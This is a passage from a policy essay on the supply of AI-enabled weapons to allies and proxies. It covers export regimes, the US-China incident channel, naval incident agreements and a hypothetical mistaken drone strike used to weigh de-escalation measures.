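Almost two years later, after a summit between President Trump and Xi, the White House announced a regular dialogue about advanced AI and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had focused on creating the channel in his talks with Chinese officials before the summit. Berkowitz adds that it wasn't clear which incidents would be serious enough or what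 each side would have to tell the other.

There is no public definition, so the best available guide is guesses by outside experts interviewed by VOA. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thinks a likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Both governments would first need rules requiring companies to report such incidents at home, and then an agreed threshold for notifying each other. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguishes accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks with AI, and says both leaders should hear quickly about anything affecting nuclear command systems.

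These descriptions don't make clear whether the channel would cover an incident involving a partner's weapon. Suppose a Philippine drone with American recognition software mistakes a Chinese coastguard ship near Second Thomas Shoal for a hostile warship and kills some of its crew. Chan's description might cover this because the accident caused serious physical harm. Triolo's example is about software breaking into computers, and Sisson's two groups don't clearly include a combat accident caused by a third country. Even if Washington used the channel, it could explain only what Manila had told it. No publicly known rule for the channel requires either government to report what its partners do with the systems it supplies.

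The channel also links only two governments, so it couldn't help directly in a crisis between the United States and Russia over Ukrainian drones, or between Israel and Iran over weapons given to Hezbollah. The Americans said in Geneva that Trump and Xi had also discussed human control over autonomous weapons at their November meeting, but RBC-Ukraine's account mentions no agreement.

### Export rules for missiles and drones

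Rules written long before modern AI deal with supply much more directly. The Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), which the G7 countries created in 1987, has 35 members, including the United States, Russia, Turkey, India and Ukraine. China, Iran, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan are not members, although China and Israel have said they follow at least some of its guidelines. Members agree on guidelines and a list of goods, and because the regime isn't a treaty, each applies them through its own export law.

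The guidelines are strictest for missiles and drones that can carry 500 kilograms for at least 300 kilometres, which members should normally refuse to export. If a member makes an exception, it must get binding assurances from the recipient's government and take responsibility for ensuring that the recipient uses the system only for the stated purpose. For other listed items that could contribute to delivering weapons of mass destruction, the recipient must promise not to modify, copy or pass them on without consent. Members should also consider the risk that exports could reach terrorists.

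These limits are based on payload and range, so they are poorly suited to the drones used in recent wars. An Iranian Shahed-136 can fly well over 1,000 kilometres, but its warhead typically weighs about 50 kilograms, a tenth of the higher limit, so members would review its export case by case. A quadcopter that flies 20 kilometres normally isn't on the list of complete drones. The limits are the same whether a pilot or software chooses the target.

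The United States has also relaxed its interpretation of the guidelines. In 2020 the first Trump administration stopped presuming that it would refuse exports of large drones that fly slower than 800 kilometres an hour. In September 2025 the State Department announced that it would review exports of advanced drones in the same way as exports of crewed military aircraft. This makes it easier for allies to buy aircraft such as the MQ-9 Reaper, a large armed drone, but it doesn't guarantee approval, and buyers still need American consent to transfer the aircraft to anyone else. Other members don't have to adopt the American interpretation, though they may find it harder to refuse a customer who could buy from the United States instead.

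The 42 members of the Wassenaar Arrangement include the United States and Russia but not China, Iran or Israel. They keep a broader list of weapons and of civilian goods with military uses. The list includes drones designed for military use, whatever their range. Members exchange information about some exports, but each decides for itself what to license.

Some rules are binding but apply only to particular suppliers or recipients. The UN Security Council banned arms deliveries to the Houthis in 2015, and the ban covers AI-enabled drones as well as rifles. In 2007 the Council banned Iran from exporting any arms. That restriction ended in 2020 and returned with other UN sanctions in September 2025, but Russia and China deny that it is in force. Since both are permanent members of the Council, enforcement is likely to be weak.

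### Software, trained models and data

The Wassenaar list includes software written specially for listed military equipment, so a European company would normally need a licence to email a drone's target-recognition program to a foreign army, even if it sent no hardware. The missile regime also treats some technical help as technology, including training people to use listed systems. But the Wassenaar rules exempt software that anyone can freely obtain, so they don't stop a drone maker from downloading an open AI model.

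The United States briefly went further. In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued a rule that would have required a licence to export the trained parameters of the most powerful closed AI models, those trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. In May, shortly before most companies had to comply, it announced that it would rescind the rule. The rule would hardly have affected drones, because training a typical object-recognition network takes very roughly 10²⁰ calculations, a millionth of the threshold. A powerful language model in a decision-support system might have reached the threshold, but the rule exempted models that anyone could download.

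Governments can share targeting data with an ally or a proxy every few minutes without an export licence under either regime, because the coordinates of a warship, for example, aren't a weapon, a component or the technical knowledge needed to build or operate one. National secrecy laws control who may send the coordinates, but they protect the supplier's secrets rather than the ship.

### Coverage of supply to third parties

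| Agreement | Binding? | Who is missing or opposed | Rule on supply to others |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCW elements and 2027–28 mandate | No | Iran is not a party; the US and Russia oppose binding rules | Transfer clause removed; experts could restore it |
| General Assembly resolutions on AI, 2025 | No | The US and Russia opposed the two on military AI and nuclear command | Concern about "unauthorized recipients" only |
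| Political Declaration | No | China, Russia, Iran | None |
| REAIM texts | No | Russia; the US and China in 2026 | General reference to irresponsible actors |
| US-China statement of 2024 | No | Covers two states | None |
| US-China incident channel | No known legal duties | Covers two states | None published |
| Missile Technology Control Regime | Only through national law | China, Iran, Israel | Yes, based on range and payload |
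| Wassenaar Arrangement | Only through national law | China, Iran, Israel | Yes, for listed arms and military software |
| Arms Trade Treaty | Yes | The US, Russia, Iran | Yes, based on the risk of misuse |
| UN arms embargoes | Yes | Russia and China dispute the one on Iran | Yes, for named suppliers or recipients |

States have made agreements on military AI and on arms supply, but neither group does much to cover the supply of military AI. A supplier may have to satisfy several sets of rules to send an ally a large armed drone, but almost none of them to send live coordinates for that ally's next strike, which involves the supplier much more closely in the attack. Apart from the US-China channel, whose scope is unknown, none of these agreements gives a supplier and its adversary a way to talk when a recipient's weapon hits the wrong ship.

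## What could keep an incident with a supplied system from growing into a war?

Before a weapon is delivered, its supplier and recipient can take steps to make a mistaken attack less likely. Rival militaries can agree on rules before a crisis, and all of these parties can exchange information after an incident. Most of the evidence that such measures work comes from naval history. Nobody seems to have tried the proposals for AI-enabled weapons in a real crisis, so the case for them rests on analogy and hypothetical incidents.

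### Before delivery

A supplier has the most influence over a recipient before delivering the weapons. At that point, it could add an escalation assessment to the Arms Trade Treaty's risk assessment, listing whose ships, aircraft and soldiers will be within range, which of them the software might misidentify as the enemy's, and how their governments would probably respond. The supplier might discover, for example, that a nuclear-armed rival sails the same class of ship as the recipient's enemy.

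The supplier could test the software in the recipient's conditions. Rosen and Anderson-Samways recommend testing the Pentagon's decision-support systems in realistic simulations, including situations with little time and a high risk of escalation. A supplier could use the same method with the recipient's coastline, weather and officers. A country under attack may not want to wait for the tests, so the supplier could deliver the weapons at once for use only in areas where a mistake would do little harm, and extend the permitted area as it finishes testing.

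In *AI and International Stability*, Horowitz and Scharre (2021) suggest that rivals also publish how they test military AI, without revealing what a particular weapon can do. They acknowledge that a rival that learns to test better will also have more effective weapons. Governments would have to decide whether they fear an adversary's unreliable weapons more than its reliable ones.

Rosen and Anderson-Samways also want one named person in the chain of command to be accountable for each engagement in which AI proposes the target. They want the military to keep readable records of the system's reasoning. The contract for a supplied weapon could name an officer in the recipient's forces who can halt launches at any hour and an official in the supplier's government who can ask for a halt.

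A halt order can't reach a munition that has no radio link. Horowitz and Scharre warn that such weapons could keep fighting after leaders have agreed to stop. They compare this to the Battle of New Orleans, which British and American troops fought in 1815 because news of a peace treaty had not reached them. Limiting how long a munition can search for targets would reduce the problem. With a six-hour limit, it might attack almost six hours after the halt order. If the recipient shortens the limit to one hour whenever tension is high, everything it has launched will be out of action within an hour of the order.

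### What two navies agreed in 1972

Rules between rivals are harder to arrange, but American and Soviet naval officers managed it during the Cold War. The United States proposed talks in 1968 after several collisions, accidents and dangerously close flights involving the two countries' ships and aircraft, according to the U.S. Naval Institute. Moscow accepted in 1970, and the two countries signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in May 1972. Smith writes in *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet* that the negotiators needed only two nine-day sessions because naval staffs treated the subject as practical and kept politics out of it.

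The agreement regulates how ships and aircraft behave and doesn't limit how many each side may have. Raynova (2016) summarises its clauses in *Avoiding and Managing Hazardous Incidents in the Euro-Atlantic Area*. Ships that watch the other navy must keep far enough away to avoid a collision. Crews may not simulate attacks by aiming guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes at the other side's ships. Each navy must warn mariners of dangerous activities three to five days in advance. After a collision or similar incident, the navies exchange information through their attachés, the naval officers at each other's embassies. They also meet at least once a year to review how the agreement is working.

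These meetings continued despite a serious dispute in 1980, a few months after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. The American ship Harlan County was watching Soviet exercises in the Barents Sea. The United States said Soviet ships and aircraft broke the agreement six times in eight days, and two more incidents followed. *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations* (Winkler, 2022) recounts how American officials considered postponing that year's meeting. A legal adviser, M. J. Cifrino, objected that Moscow might then claim the United States had broken the agreement, and that the meeting was the proper place to complain. The delegation went to Moscow as planned but declined the more lavish social events.

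In 1983 the US Navy Secretary, John Lehman, said that when the Americans raised a pattern of Soviet harassment at these meetings, "those practices stopped." The Americans had also changed how they approached Soviet bombers after the Soviets complained. Lehman had an interest in praising his own navy's agreement. But the two navies evidently found the meetings useful, since they were still holding them in July 2017, three years after Russia annexed Crimea, according to EU Reporter's *#INCSEA* (2017).

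Shugart (2024), in *Autonomy and International Stability*, concludes that the agreement made collisions and near-collisions rarer and less severe but did not eliminate them. In February 1988, for example, Soviet warships deliberately bumped two American ships in the Black Sea.

### A similar agreement for autonomous systems

Horowitz and Scharre propose an "international autonomous incidents agreement" based partly on the 1972 rules. Their other model is maritime prize law, which began in the 12th century and later governed which ships a captain could attack in wartime, how ships identified themselves and how captains had to treat captured crews. Captains needed such rules because they couldn't ask their governments for instructions at sea, and an autonomous drone without a radio link is similarly cut off. The agreement would set rules for how autonomous systems behave near other countries'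 forces. It could also require militaries to give notice before sending such systems into a disputed area, and provide for consultations and perhaps a hotline.

Horowitz and Scharre suggest the agreement as an idea to study further but don't specifically advocate it. A philanthropic fund later gave their think tank, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), $100,000 to study whether the agreement was feasible. Founders Pledge's *Developing Guardrails for Military AI Risks* reports that a participant in an expert workshop guessed afterward that people had spent more hours that day on confidence-building measures for autonomous systems than in all the time before it. The agreement was still only a suggestion in March 2026, when Horowitz's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* mentioned it as something states could adopt.

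One objection is that nobody can count or inspect software as they can missiles. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) gives the example of a Cold War treaty that banned one Soviet missile but permitted another that looked the same. Inspectors could tell them apart by measuring the neutrons from their warheads. No comparable instrument can show how a neural network will behave in a crisis. Two identical drones may run different programs, and an engineer can change either program after the inspectors leave.

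The 1972 approach partly avoids this problem because it concerns behaviour that outsiders can see. A navy can observe whether a drone keeps its distance without knowing its code. According to Shugart, one side can usually check the position, movement, lights, markings and broadcasts of the other's uncrewed systems, and sometimes whether they carry weapons. It can't readily check whether a person or software is in control, or when the system will open fire. It may not know which country owns a drone, because manufacturers sell the same model to several countries.

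Markings could help identify who owns a system. Horowitz and Scharre suggest using paint, lights, flags or radio signals to show that a system is autonomous, and a supplier could add a code that identifies the recipient. But an attacker could use a false code, and a label such as "autonomous" could mislead people if the drone switches between a pilot and software. Shugart recommends a signal to show that an operator has lost control. Crewed ships already use a similar signal at night, when a ship that can't manoeuvre as the rules require shows two red lights, one above the other.

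Such signals suit patrol drones better than munitions, because a munition that announces its approach is easy to shoot down. To keep munitions away from other countries' forces, governments could agree to exclude them from certain areas. Horowitz and Scharre mention demilitarised zones and airline routes as places to keep free of autonomous systems. Agreement is hardest to reach on the areas that most need such a rule, since a government may fear that keeping its munitions out will weaken its territorial claim.

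A state could also begin without an agreement, by announcing that its autonomous ships will fire only if someone fires at them first. If every state followed this rule, none of their ships would start a fight. Shugart recommends that the United States and its partners first declare their own rules for uncrewed systems, then negotiate small changes to existing US-China agreements, and only later seek a more comprehensive agreement.

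None of this would stop a government that wants a confrontation. In March 2023 a Russian military aircraft harassed an American Reaper drone over the Black Sea and collided with it. Indian and Chinese soldiers have fought deadly clashes since 2020 despite several border agreements, although they mostly used fists and clubs instead of firearms, which probably limited the deaths. Shugart adds that a broken agreement can make matters worse if the other side treats the violation as a reason to escalate.

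### Shared words and records

Two governments may describe the same accident in ways that mislead each other. Suppose a munition works as programmed but hits the wrong ship because it looks like the intended target. An engineer could truthfully say there was no malfunction, and the other government might conclude that the attack was deliberate. The governments would avoid this misunderstanding if they had separate terms for a technical fault, a misidentified target and an attack that a commander ordered.

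The UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, has started working on such a vocabulary. Puscas separates the risks of the technology, such as unreliable software, cyberattacks and people's misplaced trust, from the risks to global security, which are miscalculation, escalation and the spread of weapons. Her study, the first half of a UNIDIR project, deliberately proposes no measures. The second half is meant to develop them with governments and other organisations.

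A 2023 workshop hosted by OpenAI and a research group at the University of California, Berkeley, produced a more concrete list. It concerned large general-purpose models, such as those in decision-support systems, and had little to say about the guidance software in drones. Shoker, Reddie and colleagues (2023), in *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*, describe the measures that participants chose:

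- crisis hotlines
- sharing reports of incidents
- documents that describe a model's intended uses, limits and test results, often called system cards
- marks that help people identify AI-generated content and trace its origin
- joint attempts to make a model fail, known as red teaming
- joint crisis exercises
- sharing data and tests.

A supply contract could include several of these measures. For example, a system card could warn the recipient that the software was never trained on ships in fog, and marks of origin could help expose a fabricated recording of an order. But outsiders may be unable to check a system card, and a government might exaggerate what its model can do or hide the model's faults.

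Incident reports could help suppliers fix a fault before it causes a second accident. The participants didn't settle what counts as an incident, why anyone would report one honestly, or how to protect trade secrets and users' privacy. They pointed out that other industries deal with some of these problems by removing names, encrypting data or giving the reports to a trusted third party.

Reports should also include what the operators believed at the time. In 1988 the American cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. Shoker and colleagues write that the commander of a nearby American ship had correctly judged that the aircraft was civilian, but said nothing because he trusted the cruiser's Aegis combat system more than himself. A record of only the computer's output would not have included his doubts.

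### A hotline that includes the supplier

A hotline between two capitals may not be enough when a third country fired the weapon. The new US-China channel, for instance, may not cover a partner's mistakes. Existing military agreements have a few useful provisions. The Vienna Document, a set of European transparency measures, lets a state ask another to explain unusual military activity and requires a reply within 48 hours. Each state must also name a contact point for hazardous incidents. A 1989 US-Soviet agreement on dangerous military activities gave each side the right to consult an ally if an incident happened on the ally's territory. But it concerned the two superpowers' own forces, so it wouldn't have covered an ally that used a superpower's weapons.

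If two countries are fighting and each has one foreign backer, four governments may need to talk to each other. Connecting every pair would take six hotlines, or ten if a weapons manufacturer were included. One shared list of duty officers, perhaps held by a neutral country, would be more practical. Each officer would need permission to give basic facts without waiting for a minister's approval.

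Crisis hotlines also help only if both sides answer them. After an American fighter jet shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's military refused a call from the US defence secretary, Lloyd Austin. Researchers cited by Shoker and colleagues suggested that Chinese officers may see such channels as encouraging reckless American behaviour, or may fear being blamed for a mistake. Shugart thinks Beijing treats military contacts as a reward for good relations. Workshop participants also warned that a third military power could exploit crisis communications between the other two. Regular test calls about minor matters might help, because answering would then no longer be a political gesture.

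### An invented strike at sea

The following incident shows how these measures might work together. State A has sold its ally B munitions that search an area of sea and attack the first warship they find of a listed type. B is at war with its neighbour D, which state C backs. A and C are nuclear-armed rivals. D's patrol ships are the same class as some of C's, and the software can't tell them apart.

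At 2 a.m. B launches four munitions at an area where it expects to find one of D's ships. At 2.40 a munition hits one of C's ships instead and kills nine sailors. The other three have no radio link and can keep searching until 5 a.m.

The easiest way to prevent the strike would have been to warn C's ship to stay away. B could have declared a danger area weeks earlier and made it large enough to hide where it planned the ambush. This requires a recognised way to publish such warnings and a limit on the size of the areas. Without a limit, B could declare half the sea dangerous and blame any ship that entered it.

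At 2.45, C's captain knows only that something has exploded. He sends a distress call, and B's duty officer hears it and realises what has probably happened. The officer can help most by saying that three more munitions are searching, where they are and when they will stop. C's captain can then leave the area or prepare his defences, and he will be less likely to take a second strike for a new attack. This requires a radio frequency agreed by both sides and standing permission for B's officer to reveal military information. B could abuse the warning by directing the ship towards another ambush. D may also be listening, and would learn how long the munitions can fly.

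At 3.15, B's named officer halts all further launches of this munition and reports the strike to A. The contract requires him to do this within an hour, but B may be tempted to say nothing and hope that C blames someone else. A therefore needs its own way to suspend the weapon, such as refusing to issue new software keys. Suspension would remove part of B's defence during a war, which D could exploit by attacking. C could also exaggerate a future incident to get the weapon grounded again. A can reduce these risks by suspending only the munition's autonomous search and leaving B's other anti-ship weapons alone.

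At 5 a.m. the last munitions run out of fuel. An hour later C's foreign minister calls A. If the line works and someone answers, A can truthfully say that it supplied the weapon, that B has stopped launching it, that the cause is still unclear and that it will call again at noon. The two governments should have agreed beforehand that sharing such facts is not an admission of legal responsibility. A could still be using the call to gain time while it moves its own forces, so C will also watch A's bases. A and C might also make a deal without consulting B.

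At 8 a.m. B publicly states that it didn't intend to hit C's ship. Fujimoto and Benz argue that a military will struggle to explain an AI failure convincingly or guarantee that it won't happen again. An opponent may also be inclined to treat the act as deliberate, as the language models did in Payne's games. The statement is also weak evidence of B's intent, because B would probably say the same thing if it had attacked on purpose.

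Suppose C's analysts initially think there is a 40 per cent chance that the strike was deliberate. They expect B to deny any intention with a probability of 0.8 if it was deliberate and 0.9 if it was an accident. After the denial, the probability that the strike was deliberate is:

(0.4 × 0.8) / (0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.9) = 0.32 / 0.86 ≈ 0.37

The denial has hardly changed the analysts' view. Now they learn that B has also stopped using the munition. They think B would do this with a probability of only 0.2 after a deliberate attack, since it would want to keep its weapon, but 0.7 after an accident:

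(0.32 × 0.2) / (0.32 × 0.2 + 0.54 × 0.7) = 0.064 / 0.442 ≈ 0.14

The suspension is much more convincing than the denial because it leaves B worse off. It would stop being convincing if governments learned that they could attack a ship, suspend one weapon for a week and avoid retaliation.

By noon B has copied the records from its mission-planning computer, including the target list, search area, launch time and software version. The munition's own memory probably didn't survive the explosion. B gives the copy to a neutral country and sends C a hash of the files, which would expose any later changes. This is possible only if the system kept the records. But B could already have altered the files that morning or left out the most damaging ones.

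B and A may not want to share the records, which could reveal the software's weaknesses. If C learned which ships the munition ignores, it could tell D how to disguise its fleet. Fujimoto and Benz recommend that states agree on which parts of a system inspectors may see. In this case, the inspectors might not need the code. They could run pictures of C's ship through the software on a computer that A controls, and report only whether the software misidentifies the ship as D's.

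Even a successful test wouldn't prove that the strike was an accident. B might have known that C's ship was in the area and that the software would attack it, and launched the munition for that reason. To rule this out, investigators would need to see B's intelligence reports from that night, the records B is least likely to hand over.

The next morning the three governments consider a joint investigation. C has the wreckage, B has the planning records and A has the software, so each has evidence the others need. The Open Skies Treaty, which allowed members to fly unarmed observation aircraft over one another's territory, is a partial precedent. If an aircraft had an accident, the country it was flying over was to investigate with the participation of the country that had sent it. The United States and Russia have since left the treaty. A joint investigation would take weeks, but agreeing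 to one could help C's government immediately, because the government could tell an angry public that it was waiting for the findings. B might abuse this by prolonging the investigation until people lost interest.

A government's claim that a strike was an accident becomes harder to believe when it has to be repeated. If one launch in 2,000 hits one of C's ships by mistake and B launches 200 munitions a year, the chance of at least one such accident in a year is about 10 per cent, but the chance of two or more is only about 0.5 per cent. A second strike should therefore make C much more suspicious, unless B resumed using the munition before anyone had fixed the fault. A supplier that wants the first explanation to be believed has a strong reason to keep the weapon suspended until its engineers have found the cause.

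### What the measures need from a rival

The table ranks the measures by how much cooperation they require from the other side, starting with the least.

| What the rival must do | Measures | If the rival refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Escalation assessment, testing, limits on targets, areas and search time, records, named officers, suspension | They still reduce the risk of an accident or a repeat |
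| Listen | Danger-area warnings, loss-of-control signals, statements that a strike was unintended | The sender may have revealed information for nothing |
| Answer | Contact points, hotlines that include suppliers | Governments have to guess or use intermediaries |
| Follow the same rules | Markings, rules of behaviour, areas without autonomous systems | The first side may stop following them too |
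| Share evidence | Incident reports, joint tests, joint investigation | Each side publishes its own version |

A supplier could include every measure in the first row in its next contract. These measures are also the most reliable in a crisis because they don't depend on the other side's goodwill. Shugart expects that governments might set aside agreements on uncrewed systems in a full-blown crisis between the United States and China, and he sees more value in using them in normal times to prevent such a crisis.

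But C can't learn from the measures in the first row why its sailors died. Someone has to tell C, and C has to believe the explanation. A contact point needs less trust than an agreed set of rules and costs very little, so rivals could sensibly start there. The 1972 agreement suggests that military officers may find such contact easier than politicians do.

### When the recipient is an armed group

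Armed groups don't normally sign arms agreements between states, and they may not have a duty officer who can take a call. But their patron can sign an agreement not to supply autonomous weapons without a time limit, a stored boundary and a record of each launch. The rules on landmines already go further and forbid parties to transfer mines to such groups. A patron may be unable to make a group keep its promises, but it can stop sending parts if the group removes the limits.

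Many patrons will object that joining a hotline would reveal that they supply the group. They could instead send messages through a third country. For example, a patron could say it has "asked those with influence" to stop launches until noon. If the launches then stop, the adversary will learn something about who controls them, but the patron can still deny the connection in public. This may be enough for two governments that both want to avoid a war.

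An armed group may have a reason to contradict its patron. A state that hits the wrong ship usually wants to call it an accident, but an armed group may gain support by claiming that it attacked a powerful country on purpose. The Houthis claimed responsibility for the attack on Abqaiq even though UN experts doubted that they had launched it. If a group boasts about a strike that its patron privately describes as a mistake, the adversary has little reason to believe the patron unless the launches stop.
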